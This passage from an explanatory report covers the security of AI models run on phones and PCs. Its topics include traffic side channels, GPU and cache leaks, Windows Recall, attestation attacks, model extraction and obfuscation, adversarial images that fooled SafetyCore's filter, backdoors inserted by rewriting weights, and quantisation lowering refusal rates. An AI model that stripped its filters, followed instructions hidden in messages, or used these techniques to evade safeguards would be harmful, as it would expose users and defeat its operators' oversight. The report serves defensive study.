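| The operator's ability to see abuse and fix faults | Attackers who spread their work over many accounts | Owners who block reports or refuse updates |

The owner's control over the device matters most for the safeguards. An owner only has to delete the filter once, while a user of a model on a server has to get past the filter with every forbidden request.

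Whether moving a model to the device puts its correct operation at risk depends on who relies on the answer. Someone who uses a translation app has no reason to sabotage it. But suppose a bank's app uses a model on the phone to compare a customer's face with a passport photograph, and sends the bank only the word "match". A thief can install the app on their own phone and send "match" without fooling the model. The bank can prevent this by making the comparison on its server, although the thief may still replace the camera's picture with a false video.

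An attacker can also make a model perform worse without changing its files. Huang and colleagues describe researchers who did this by repackaging Android apps with code that changed how the apps resized, rotated or coloured pictures before passing them to the model.

Availability is usually better on the device. The model works on a plane and during the provider's outages, and it keeps working if the provider withdraws the service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Attackers can't flood a million phones as they can a single service, but they may be able to slow each phone down. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that poisons the training data so that each input activates more of the network. The model then uses more energy and takes longer to answer, with no loss of accuracy. The effect varies between phones because only some chips save power by skipping inactive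 parts of the network.

Faults are harder to fix on devices. On a server, the provider can replace a weak filter for everyone at once. If 95% of 10 million phones install an update within a month, 500,000 still have the old filter, and an attacker can keep an old copy. The provider may also take longer to learn of the weakness, because it no longer sees users' requests. An app can report suspicious use, but each report reduces users' privacy, and an attacker can block it.

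### What local processing keeps private

If the whole computation runs on the device, the provider doesn't need the user's data and can't lose it, sell it or hand it to a court. There is also no central store to break into. An intruder on a server that holds ten million people's conversations may get all of them at once, while a thief who unlocks a phone gets one person's. A flaw in a popular app could expose millions of phones, but the attacker would still have to reach each one. The advantage is smaller if the server deletes conversations promptly, and it disappears if the app backs them up to the cloud.

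Local processing also prevents a leak through the size and timing of a chatbot's encrypted messages. Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces them, and encryption adds a constant amount to the size of each piece. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record a sequence of sizes and delays that depends on the answer.

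McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this sequence reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted replies and tested them on versions left out of training. In the paper's table, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where 100% means perfect separation.

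McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those about money laundering with no false alarms.

That projection rests on a small test. For several of the same models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce exactly this drop, so the test probably included about 2,340 of them. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 2,340 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.13%, or about 13 false alarms for every target conversation. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the targets would be right about only 1.5% of the conversations they flagged. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading,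 but also point out that attackers could do better than the test by collecting more training data or watching several conversations by the same person.

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other companies declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, concludes that the attack is no longer a practical risk on the company's Azure service.

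*NetEcho* (2025), by contrast, examined defences in seven kinds of deployment and judged them ineffective. It reports an average success rate of 95% for an attack that tries to recover both the prompts and the answers. Padding that hinders one kind of traffic analysis may not hinder another, so people who would be in danger if an observer learned the topic of their conversation shouldn't rely on padding.

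In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models. Their classifier identified the type of prompt, such as a summary or a piece of code, with an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six types. For teams of AI agents, accuracy on the type of task reached 90.7%. However, real traffic is far more varied than the traffic in this study. The researchers ran the models on their own equipment, used only ten prompts of each type, and tested only types the classifier had been trained on.

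A model on the device sends no answers over the network, so an observer has no such traffic to record. But a local agent still produces traffic when it searches the web. Pouryousef and colleagues cite work in which traffic from AI-driven browsing exposed a broad profile of the user.

### How data leaks on the device

Keeping data on the device protects it from the provider and the network, but other programs on the same machine may still be able to read it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw in some GPUs, which did not clear a small, fast area of memory after one program finished using it, so the next program could read what was left. Trail of Bits, a security company, tested 11 devices and found the flaw in products from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD.

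On an AMD desktop card, each chatbot query leaked about 181 megabytes of data. The attacker used the leaked data to identify which open-weight model the victim was running, and downloaded the same weights. The attacker then watched for the list of about four kilobytes of numbers that enters the model's last layer, and repeated the final calculation to recover each piece of the answer. The program that reads the memory can be less than ten lines long and normally needs no special permissions. Trail of Bits made the demonstration easier by replacing part of the chatbot software with a version that kept the whole list in the leaking memory. The attack also relied on the model being public, and a private one would be harder to eavesdrop on.

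Fixes have been uneven. When Trail of Bits published the flaw in January 2024, Apple had fixed its newest processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip still leaked. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a bulletin last revised in July 2025, describes a protective mode that clears data between programs and stops them from running side by side. The mode can slow the GPU and is off unless an administrator turns it on, so many AMD computers with up-to-date drivers are probably still exposed. Servers that share a GPU between customers may have the same problem, and CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports the researchers' view that AI software in data centres may also be affected.

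A more recent attack uses the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. After a language model picks a token, the software looks up its text in a table, where different tokens are stored in different parts. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) ran a spying program on the same processor core as the chatbot. The program timed access to its own data to detect which parts of the cache each lookup had disturbed. Many tokens leave similar traces, so the researchers trained a language model to turn a series of traces into likely text.

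To train it, the attacker needs examples of text paired with traces. Popular software for running local models accepts requests from any program on the computer, so the spying program can send prompts to the victim's model and record the traces. In one test, 250 well-chosen prompts were enough and took about six minutes.

On a desktop computer under controlled conditions, Weiss and colleagues recovered the gist of an answer's opening 61.6% of the time. The rate was 30.1% against a live agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. Their criterion for success was lenient, and one reconstruction that passed had replaced "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" with "Cyanobacteria and fungi". The attack recovers the model's answers but not the user's prompts, although answers often reveal what the user asked. Users can block it by switching off the feature that lets two programs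 share a core, but this can reduce the computer's performance by 25% to 35%.

Malware on an ordinary desktop can often read the user's files or record the screen, which is far simpler than a cache attack. The cache attack matters most where the operating system prevents malware from doing either.

#### Stored screenshots

Malware can find out what a user does more easily if an AI feature already keeps a record of it. Recall, a feature of Windows 11, takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the results on the computer so that people can search their past activity. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024 after the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could read its unencrypted database.

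Microsoft then redesigned Recall. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, it promised that Windows would decrypt screenshots only after the user had proved their identity. SecurityWeek reports that the new version protects the encryption keys with the computer's security chip and handles the screenshots in an enclave, an isolated area of memory. Users can also remove Recall completely. Microsoft relaunched it in April 2025.

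In March 2026, Hagenah reported another way to get the data. His program waits until the user opens Recall with a fingerprint or face scan, then takes the decrypted screenshots from the program that displays them, which runs outside the enclave. It needs no administrator rights and doesn't attack the encryption or the enclave, both of which he considers sound. iTnews reports that Hagenah could also extract some screenshots and metadata without a fingerprint or face scan.

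Microsoft closed the case in April, saying Recall was designed to work this way. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, the company said a time limit on each login and a restriction on repeated queries reduce the harm. Hagenah replied that the protected area ends too early.

They agree on most of the facts but disagree about the threat model. Microsoft, like many makers of operating systems, doesn't count it as a security failure when a program running under the user's account reads data that the user has just unlocked. But malware that runs this way is one of the most likely threats to a store of screenshots, and Microsoft had said that the design would restrict it. People who worry about it can store less. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes controls for pausing Recall and for deleting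 everything from a given period or app. According to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, Microsoft has since been testing an alternative called Context Vault, in which users add material by hand. Context Vault can also use AI in the cloud, so some of that material may leave the computer.

#### Open doors and outgoing data

Owners can also expose a local model to the internet by mistake. Ollama, a widely used program for running models at home, accepts requests only from the same computer by default and requires no password. If the owner allows other devices to connect and no firewall blocks outside traffic, strangers can connect too. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama machines open to the internet in 130 countries. Almost half of them advertised the ability to use tools. A stranger who finds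 such a machine can use its computing power and may be able to misuse any private files or accounts connected to its tools.

Finally, the app itself can send data out. "Runs on your device" usually describes only the model's computation. The same app may upload crash reports, usage statistics or backups, or pass difficult requests to a larger model on a server. Microsoft says, for example, that Windows may send some diagnostic data from Recall, depending on the user's privacy settings. A company can check an app by giving it documents that contain marked phrases, using it normally for several days, and inspecting everything it sends before the data is encrypted.

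### Servers that hide requests from their operator

Some tasks need a larger model than a phone can run. For these, Apple and Google have built servers designed so that even the operator can't read what users send. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

With an ordinary server, users depend on the provider's promise not to look at or keep their data. In Apple's design, the phone encrypts each request so that only particular machines can read it. Those machines lack the tools that administrators normally use to log in and inspect them, and they delete each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder for an attacker to direct one person's requests to a machine the attacker has tampered with.

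The phone needs some way of knowing that the machine at the other end really works like this. Attestation provides it, and in outline it has five steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the processor and certifies the matching public key, with which anyone can check the signatures.
2. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it.
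3. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys inside its protected memory. The hardware signs a statement that contains the software's hashes and the public half of the new pair.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hashes with a public list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request with the server's public key. Only the software that passed the check holds the private key needed to read it.

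If the operator installs a version that copies requests to a disk, the hash changes and the phone won't send anything. The operator could add the new version to the approved list, but the list is public, so outside researchers might notice.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. A version with a serious bug still passes the check, so people outside the company have to examine the software. Apple publishes the software its servers run, provides tools for testing it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

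The security company NCC Group examined Private AI Compute for Google between April and September 2025. The reviewers found that timing differences at the relay could reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions. Google considered this a low risk because many people use the system at once. They also found three weaknesses in the attestation system, which Google was preparing to fix. NCC Group concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. That exception matters because Google designs much of the hardware, writes the software and runs the buildings that house the system.

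Attestation also fails if someone steals the signing key from the first step. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors. In each attack, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory chips, using equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered signing keys, which an attacker can use to sign a false statement about an unprotected machine. A phone that accepts the statement will send its requests to that machine.

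Intel and AMD responded that their protections aren't meant to stop someone with physical access to the machine. An outsider on the internet can't carry out these attacks, but a data-centre employee or the operator could, even though the system is meant to protect users from its operator. The risk also varies between designs. Google's system relies partly on AMD's memory protection, while Apple uses its own processors, which the three attacks did not target. Apple also says it photographs the inside of each server before sealing it and that an outside observer monitors its checks.

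Such a server comes closer than an ordinary server to protecting the user's data as well as a phone does, and the provider keeps the weights and can fix faults for everyone at once. But the phone still has to send each request over a network, so the service doesn't work offline, and if the service streams its answers without padding, an observer can analyse their sizes as in *Whisper Leak*. The operator is also less likely to notice abuse. A filter can run in the protected memory and block single requests, but a monitor that adds up an account's flags over weeks needs a record linking requests to the account, which private servers of this kind are built not to keep.

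## Taking, altering and protecting models stored on devices

Anyone who installs an app that runs a model on their device can try to copy the model, change it or use it to plan attacks on other people. Developers can make this harder, but doing so makes the model slower, less accurate or more demanding of memory.

### How a model sits inside an app

An app that runs a model needs a model file and a runtime, a library that reads the file and does the arithmetic. The file describes the network as a series of standard layers with their weights. As Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) point out in *Breaking SafetyCore*, it contains no instructions for the processor; the runtime supplies the code for each layer. Most developers use one of a few runtimes, because writing fast code for every kind of phone chip takes a lot of work. Most of these runtimes are open source, so anyone can study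 how they load a model.

When the user opens a feature that needs the model, the runtime copies the weights from storage into memory. It then passes the heavy arithmetic to the main processor, the graphics chip or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for AI. The weights therefore exist in several places, and protecting only the stored file leaves them exposed in the others.

Developers often encrypt the model file, which adds little delay. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, found that a common method decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. But the app has to decrypt the model before running it, and the phone's owner can then inspect the app's memory for the decrypted weights. Some methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far too slow for practical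 use.

Encryption is less effective for models stored on phones than for messages, whose senders trust the recipient and want to keep out everyone else. The phone's user may be the attacker, and the app has to give the phone everything it needs to decrypt the model. Some developers even ship the key or licence file unprotected inside the app.

### How often researchers recovered the models

Sun, Sun and Lu (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that carried their own models. In the final version, from August 2021, they report that 602 of these apps (41%) did not protect their models at all. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores.

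The researchers then installed 82 of the apps that seemed to have encrypted models and tried to read the decrypted weights from memory. They never got a working test for 53 of them, in part because many apps required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the other 29. The paper reports this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and with so few apps the 95% interval runs from 44% to 77%. They also chose many of the apps because they were popular, so the rate may not hold for apps in general.

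Those 18 recoveries affected many more apps, because developers often buy the same face-recognition model. Sun and colleagues found the same models with the same protection in 347 apps, about 40% of those with protected models. One model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, appeared in 81 apps.

Extra encryption did not help much. One lending app encrypted its models several times, but the researchers still found them decrypted in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of the model's more than a thousand input features, and the researchers recovered that list too. Many apps also kept the decrypted weights for longer than necessary. For 12 of the 15 models that the study describes individually, the app still held a complete copy just before releasing the memory.

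Nayan and colleagues later ran the same search program on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Without any decryption they could read 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones, and the share rose over the four years. These are percentages of models, while the earlier study's 41% is a percentage of apps, so the two studies don't show whether protection has improved since 2021.

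They had much less success recovering encrypted models from memory. They tried ten and did not get a complete, usable model from any of them. Some apps blocked the inspection tools, some never ran their models, and others required registration or a bank account. The older tool also had trouble recognising models in memory because developers had moved to newer formats. These results are weak evidence that encryption works, since some of the models never loaded, but they do show that stealing an encrypted model takes manual work on each app. Nayan and colleagues therefore consider ordinary encryption highly effective against thieves who collect thousands of models. It is less of an obstacle to a competitor who wants one particular model, because they only have to do that work for one app.

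Even a complete stolen model may be of little use at first, because the thief still has to find out what kind of input it expects and what each output means. This often requires studying the rest of the app's code.

### From a copied model to a fooled app

A thief who has the weights is close to having white-box access. The formats used on phones usually leave out the machinery for computing gradients, but Huang and colleagues describe tools that rebuild it. Quantisation is no real obstacle either. A phone model typically stores each weight w as a whole number q, together with a scale s and an offset z, so that

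w ≈ s × (q − z).

With s = 0.02, z = 10 and q = 60, for example, the weight is about 1.0. The file also contains s and z, because the model needs them to work. The attacker can therefore recover each weight to within a small rounding error, unless the original value was outside the range the format can store.

Some attackers can fool a model without having its exact weights. Many developers start from a public model and train it a little further for their own task, which is called transfer learning. In one attack that Huang and colleagues describe, researchers identified the public model behind each app, built a model similar to the app's and used it to make adversarial examples. These fooled 38 of 53 Android apps (72%). All 53 had used transfer learning, so this success rate doesn't apply to apps whose models were trained from scratch.

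#### The SafetyCore case

SafetyCore, which Google added to Android in November 2024, is a service that other apps can use to check whether a picture contains sensitive content such as nudity. When Guyomard and colleagues studied it in 2025, only Google Messages used it. If SafetyCore's model detects nudity, the app blurs the picture and shows a warning. The model runs on the phone so that private pictures never have to go to a server.

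The researchers, from the company Skyld AI, wanted to know whether someone with no inside information could take the model and use it to control what the filter blurred. They tested one version of the service on one phone, a Pixel 6. The model file was not encrypted. From the model's structure and its outputs for sample pictures, they worked out that it gives each picture four scores, and that a score above 0.5 indicates sensitive content. They then built a copy that allowed gradients to be computed, and noticed no significant difference in behaviour from the original.

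The researchers used projected gradient descent, a search that testers also use on image classifiers, to make small changes to three harmless pictures. The original model classified all three altered pictures as explicit. When the researchers sent them to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three and showed its warning. This is stronger evidence than most laboratory attacks provide, because the pictures triggered the filter in the real app after being sent in a real message.

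Leaving an explicit picture unblurred would be a more serious failure than wrongly blurring a holiday photograph, which does little harm. Guyomard and colleagues write that the same method can make the app miss explicit pictures, but for ethical reasons they did not show it. The claim is plausible, since the search only needs a different target. But a few pictures can't establish a success rate, and changes this small may not survive the resizing and compression that shared pictures often go through.

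The researchers also argue that an attacker could bypass the filter on every Android device, because all the devices share the same model. That is a reasonable concern for phones with the version they tested. But they acknowledge that adversarial examples may not work on a later version, so Google could disrupt an attack by updating the model, at least until the attacker extracted the new one. In another attack, the researchers tried to reconstruct the kind of pictures Google had used for training, but their search quickly failed.

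Encrypting the model file would have slowed the researchers down, but they argue that an attacker with full control of a phone can still capture a model as the runtime loads it.

### Altering the stored model

An attacker who can write to the model file can change what the model does. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that adds a branch to the network. The branch detects a trigger and changes the model's answer when the trigger appears. In a newer attack, TYPHON, the attacker rewrites a few selected weights without any training. The model still handles ordinary inputs well, so the user may notice nothing. Finding the right weights is hard, because a model may have millions and a careless change would reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

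Getting the altered model to a victim is harder still. A change on the attacker's own phone affects other people only if they rely on results from that phone, as a bank does when its app checks a customer's face. To change the model on someone else's phone, the attacker has to break into the phone or persuade the victim to install an altered copy of the app. Developers can have the app check the model's hash before each use to detect changes to the file. But the check runs on the same device, so someone who can replace the model may be able to remove the check too.

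### Obfuscation

Obfuscation disguises a model while leaving its answers the same. Early tools gave the layers meaningless names, moved the weights out of the model file and added layers that did nothing. These changes make the file hard to read, but each layer still receives its true weights when the model runs.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, wrote a program that monitors a disguised model as it runs. They tested it on ten models, including two from real apps that recognise fruit and skin cancer. On average, it recovered 98.76% of the weights and correctly identified 99.89% of layers as real or fake. The process took between 5 and 20 minutes per model.

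Their own tool, also called DynaMO, keeps some of the true weights out of memory altogether. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a number a and divides those of a later layer by a, so the two changes cancel:

(W₂/a) × (a × W₁ × x) = W₂ × W₁ × x.

Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 24. With a = 0.5, the stored weights become 1.5 and 8, and the same input becomes 3 and then 24. Someone who reads the memory finds 1.5 and 8, because the program never restores the original 3 and 4. The tool chooses the paired layers at random, and they need not be next to each other. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the method can work across a common non-linear step if the tool adds an extra layer.

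According to Huang and colleagues, the same kind of attack recovers 52.52% of the weights when DynaMO is used, down from 98.76%, and DynaMO uses 28.1% more memory. Zhou and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but they compare it with existing obfuscation, and one of their earlier tools already needed about 20% more memory.

The 52.52% figure overstates the protection against some attackers. The test counts a layer's weights as recovered only if they match the originals almost exactly, so weights that are all exactly half their true size count as a failure for the attacker. But the disguised model gives the same answers as the original, so a thief who copies all of it can run it in a rival product, or search it for adversarial examples, without learning the true weights. This kind of obfuscation is more useful against someone who wants to study the model's design or reuse individual layers.

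### Binding a model to its app

A developer can also protect a model from theft by making it useless outside its own app. The MMGuard tool rewrites the model so that it needs an additional secret input, which the app computes from the digital signatures that identify the app and its owner. With the wrong secret, the model unpacks the wrong weights and gives poor answers. MMGuard also protects against tampering, because the app checks the model's hash at startup and quits if the file has changed.

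Huang and colleagues report that this adds an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up time, an increase of 50% to 69%. A user would notice the delay when opening a camera filter, though it occurs only once per start. The tool worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and failed on the rest mainly because it didn't support their types of model or layer.

A thief who copies only the file gets a model that doesn't work. But the genuine app must be able to compute the secret on any customer's phone, and Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker can study or modify the code that does so. Binding therefore makes theft harder in much the same way as encryption does. Its hash check is most useful to customers who run the genuine app and want to know that nobody has altered the model.

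### Isolating the whole model

A trusted execution environment offers stronger protection, because even someone who controls the phone's main operating system cannot read the environment's memory. The model stays encrypted in storage, and the phone decrypts it only inside the environment.

Phone makers designed these protected areas for small jobs such as checking a fingerprint, but *TZ-LLM* describes a language model with 8 billion weights that needs about 8 gigabytes of memory at reduced precision. Permanently reserving that much memory would leave too little for other apps. If the phone reserves it only when the user asks a question, preparing the memory, loading the model and decrypting it adds 11.6 seconds. The protected area also normally has no access to the NPU, and without the NPU the test device took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens.

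TZ-LLM reduces both delays. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can start computing with the first layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. After an answer, it can keep some of the early layers in protected memory if there is room, so that the next answer can start sooner. To share the NPU, the designers put a small control program of about 1,000 lines inside the protected area and left scheduling and power management to the ordinary control program outside it. Putting the full program of about 60,000 lines in the protected area would create more places for security flaws.

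On average, protecting the model increased the time to the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%, depending on the model and the task, and slowed later tokens by 1.3% to 4.9%. A model that takes four seconds to start answering without protection would take 4.2 to 5.1 seconds with it. The unprotected version used the same faster loading method, so the comparison is fair. However, the designers measured this on a small development board, and results on a commercial phone might differ.

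These figures measure speed. The security depends on the protected operating system, the NPU program and the software that runs the model all being free of exploitable flaws, which a tester would have to check separately. The threat model also leaves out side channels, such as power use or timing, which researchers have used to work out the structure of other models. Few developers can use this protection today, because phones lack a widely adopted way for ordinary apps to run their models inside the protected area.

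Isolation also leaves the model's answers visible. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers recorded an app's answers to many inputs, trained a substitute model on them and made adversarial examples that also fooled the original. An isolated email assistant would still read a stranger's message and could follow an instruction hidden in it.

### Isolating part of the model

Many designs protect only part of the model to save time and memory. The phone runs a few sensitive layers in the protected area and sends the rest to its graphics chip, where the phone's owner can read them. One such system, TensorShield, protects the most revealing weights. Huang and colleagues report that it comes close to the security of full isolation and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier protected systems, though developers must first measure the hardware, which takes 23 to 85 minutes.

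Other designs also disguise the exposed weights. ShadowNet, for example, transforms them before they leave the protected area and corrects the results when they come back. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results on the original models but could not test it on models they had collected from real apps. To use ShadowNet, a developer has to prepare the model, choose a disguise, split the model by a set of rules, generate the protected weights and write two programs to run the parts, which few app developers would take the trouble to do.

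The disguise can fail if the private model started as a public one. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker can estimate the hidden weights from the public model. Suppose the public model contains two groups of weights, (3, 4) and (4, −3), and training changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (4.1, −2.9). The system disguises them by multiplying the first group by 5 and the second by 2, then swapping their order. The attacker sees (8.2, −5.8) and (15.5, 19.5).

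If you draw each pair as an arrow, multiplying it by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. The arrow for (15.5, 19.5) points almost the same way as the one for (3, 4), so the attacker can match them. The first arrow is about 4.98 times as long as the second, and dividing (15.5, 19.5) by 4.98 gives roughly (3.11, 3.91), very close to the private weights. Real groups contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated arrows with that many numbers are usually almost at right angles, which makes the correct match easier to spot.

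An attack called ArrowMatch compares directions in this way, and Huang and colleagues report that it recovered private weights from systems with light disguises. A defence called ArrowCloak randomises the directions. It adds 46% overhead to a system with no disguise, and undoing the disguise inside the protected area takes about 41% of the running time. The same researchers built the attack and the defence, so an independent test would be more convincing.

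TEESlice avoids the problem by splitting the model before training. The exposed part stays the same as the public model, and all the private training goes into small pieces kept in the protected area, so an attacker who reads the exposed part learns only what anyone could download. But the developer has to redesign and retrain the model to use this method, so it doesn't help with a model that is already finished.

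### Watermarking

A watermark can help an owner prove that a rival's app contains a stolen model, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The owner in effect plants a backdoor, training or editing the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret mark, such as a small square in a corner. If a suspect app makes the same mistake on marked images, it probably contains the same model.

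*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to the models in apps that developers have already submitted. The tool rebuilds each model in an editable form, then calculates new weights for one of the last layers without training. The calculation needs example images, which the tool generates if the store has no suitable data.

In tests on three kinds of network and four sets of images, the tool's own method gave the planted answer for more than 80% of marked images in every case. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the data available. With plenty of suitable images, the models lost less than one percentage point. When the store didn't know the names of the model's categories, the worst loss was 12.76 points, from 88.06% to 75.30%, in a model that read road signs. No developer would accept such a loss in an app that people rely on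 for safety, so the store would need the developer's help to get better data.

The researchers count a model as stolen if it gives the planted answer for at least 40% of marked images. They chose this threshold after testing 100 watermarked and 100 clean models, and report that it produced no false accusations. By the rule of three, no errors in 100 clean models is consistent with a false accusation rate of up to about 3%. A store that checked thousands of apps would therefore need more evidence before accusing anyone.

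The tool watermarked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81.14%. Those apps contained 1,345 readable models and only 21 encrypted ones, though the search covered only one common format and may have missed encrypted files with unusual names.

The test of whether a thief can remove the watermark has a serious gap. The watermark survived all three attacks the researchers tried, which copy a model through its answers. They didn't test further training or deleting little-used weights, two standard ways to remove a watermark, arguing that models on phones don't allow either. But their own tool makes such models writable, and other tools restore the gradients needed for training. A determined thief could use both methods, so these results are little evidence of whether the watermark would survive.

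### What holding the model lets an attacker do

Guyomard and colleagues conclude that once attackers have a model, they can defeat it fairly easily. Huang and colleagues are more cautious, because having a copy of the model doesn't let an attacker choose the inputs other people give to their own copies.

The disagreement is largely about who supplies the input. In Google Messages, the sender chooses the picture and the recipient's phone checks it, so an attacker who has practised on a copy of the model can send the resulting picture to anyone. Patients photograph their own skin for the skin-cancer app, so the main risk from a stolen model is commercial. With the bank's face check, the person in front of the camera may be the attacker, who needs no access to anyone else's phone.

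Like Google Messages, the company's email assistant receives messages from strangers. A former employee or a thief with one stolen laptop can keep a copy of the model and its filter and test messages against them for as long as they like. The company would be wise to assume that some outsiders have the filter.

Most of the protections above would do little for that company, because they aim to keep the model secret or prove who owns it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* found this imbalance across the field, with a third of attack papers but no defence papers dealing with adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues do list obfuscation as a defence against adversarial examples, since an attacker who can't read a model has more trouble finding its weaknesses. But hiding the weights doesn't remove those weaknesses, as the attacks with substitute models show. Developers who use adversarial training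 to make the model itself harder to fool still have to test whether the benefit remains after they shrink the model to fit on a phone.

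## Testing the version of a model that ships to the device

Customers rarely install the same model that the developer evaluated. Before release, someone compresses the weights, converts them for the device's runtime and adds filters small enough to run beside the model. Any of these steps can change how the system behaves, so developers need to test the compressed model with its filters on a real device, but many don't. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often make the compressed copy with a single command, and that people usually check only whether it is still capable.

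### What rounding does to a model

In its simplest form, without an offset, quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of the scale s:

ŵ = s × round(w/s).

The whole number round(w/s) can take 16 values at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. A model with 3 billion weights needs 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales.

Suppose a tiny model refuses a request if its three weights add up to more than zero. The weights are 0.343, 0.241 and −0.562, so the sum is 0.022 and the model refuses. At 4 bits with s = 0.1, the weights become 0.3, 0.2 and −0.6, so the sum is −0.1 and the model answers. At 8 bits with s = 0.005, they become 0.345, 0.240 and −0.560, so the sum is 0.025 and the model still refuses.

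In a real model, most of the rounding errors cancel out, so a 4-bit copy is nearly as capable as the original. Rounding is most likely to change the response to requests that the original only just refused or only just answered, so it can make a model more or less compliant.

Developers also prune models, setting the smallest weights to zero. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that pruned models refused less, by amounts that varied widely. Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its safe behaviour even with a fifth of its weights removed.

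### Refusals after quantisation

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six language models, none much larger than 7 billion weights. In ten of the versions, answers stayed about as good as before while refusals of harmful requests fell by more than ten percentage points. In the worst case, a small Llama model's refusals fell by 68 points while its answers moved closer to the reference answers, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it.

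| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is based on a language model's judgments, while the 68-point fall comes from a different count of refusals. The size of the worst failures differs between the two measures, but in both they occur with AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to guide how they round the model's weights.

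The compression methods AWQ and GPTQ do not always make a model less safe. In Kadadekar's study, they cut a 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusals by 21 to 23 points. Kaya tested a model of the same name and size on jailbreak prompts and found that AWQ made no significant difference, while GPTQ made the model comply 5.2 points less often. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave safe answers 92.9% of the time before compression, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Another method, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of the model's answers invalid, which any quality check would catch.

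Kaya's experiments help explain why the results vary so much. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a second test, which supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

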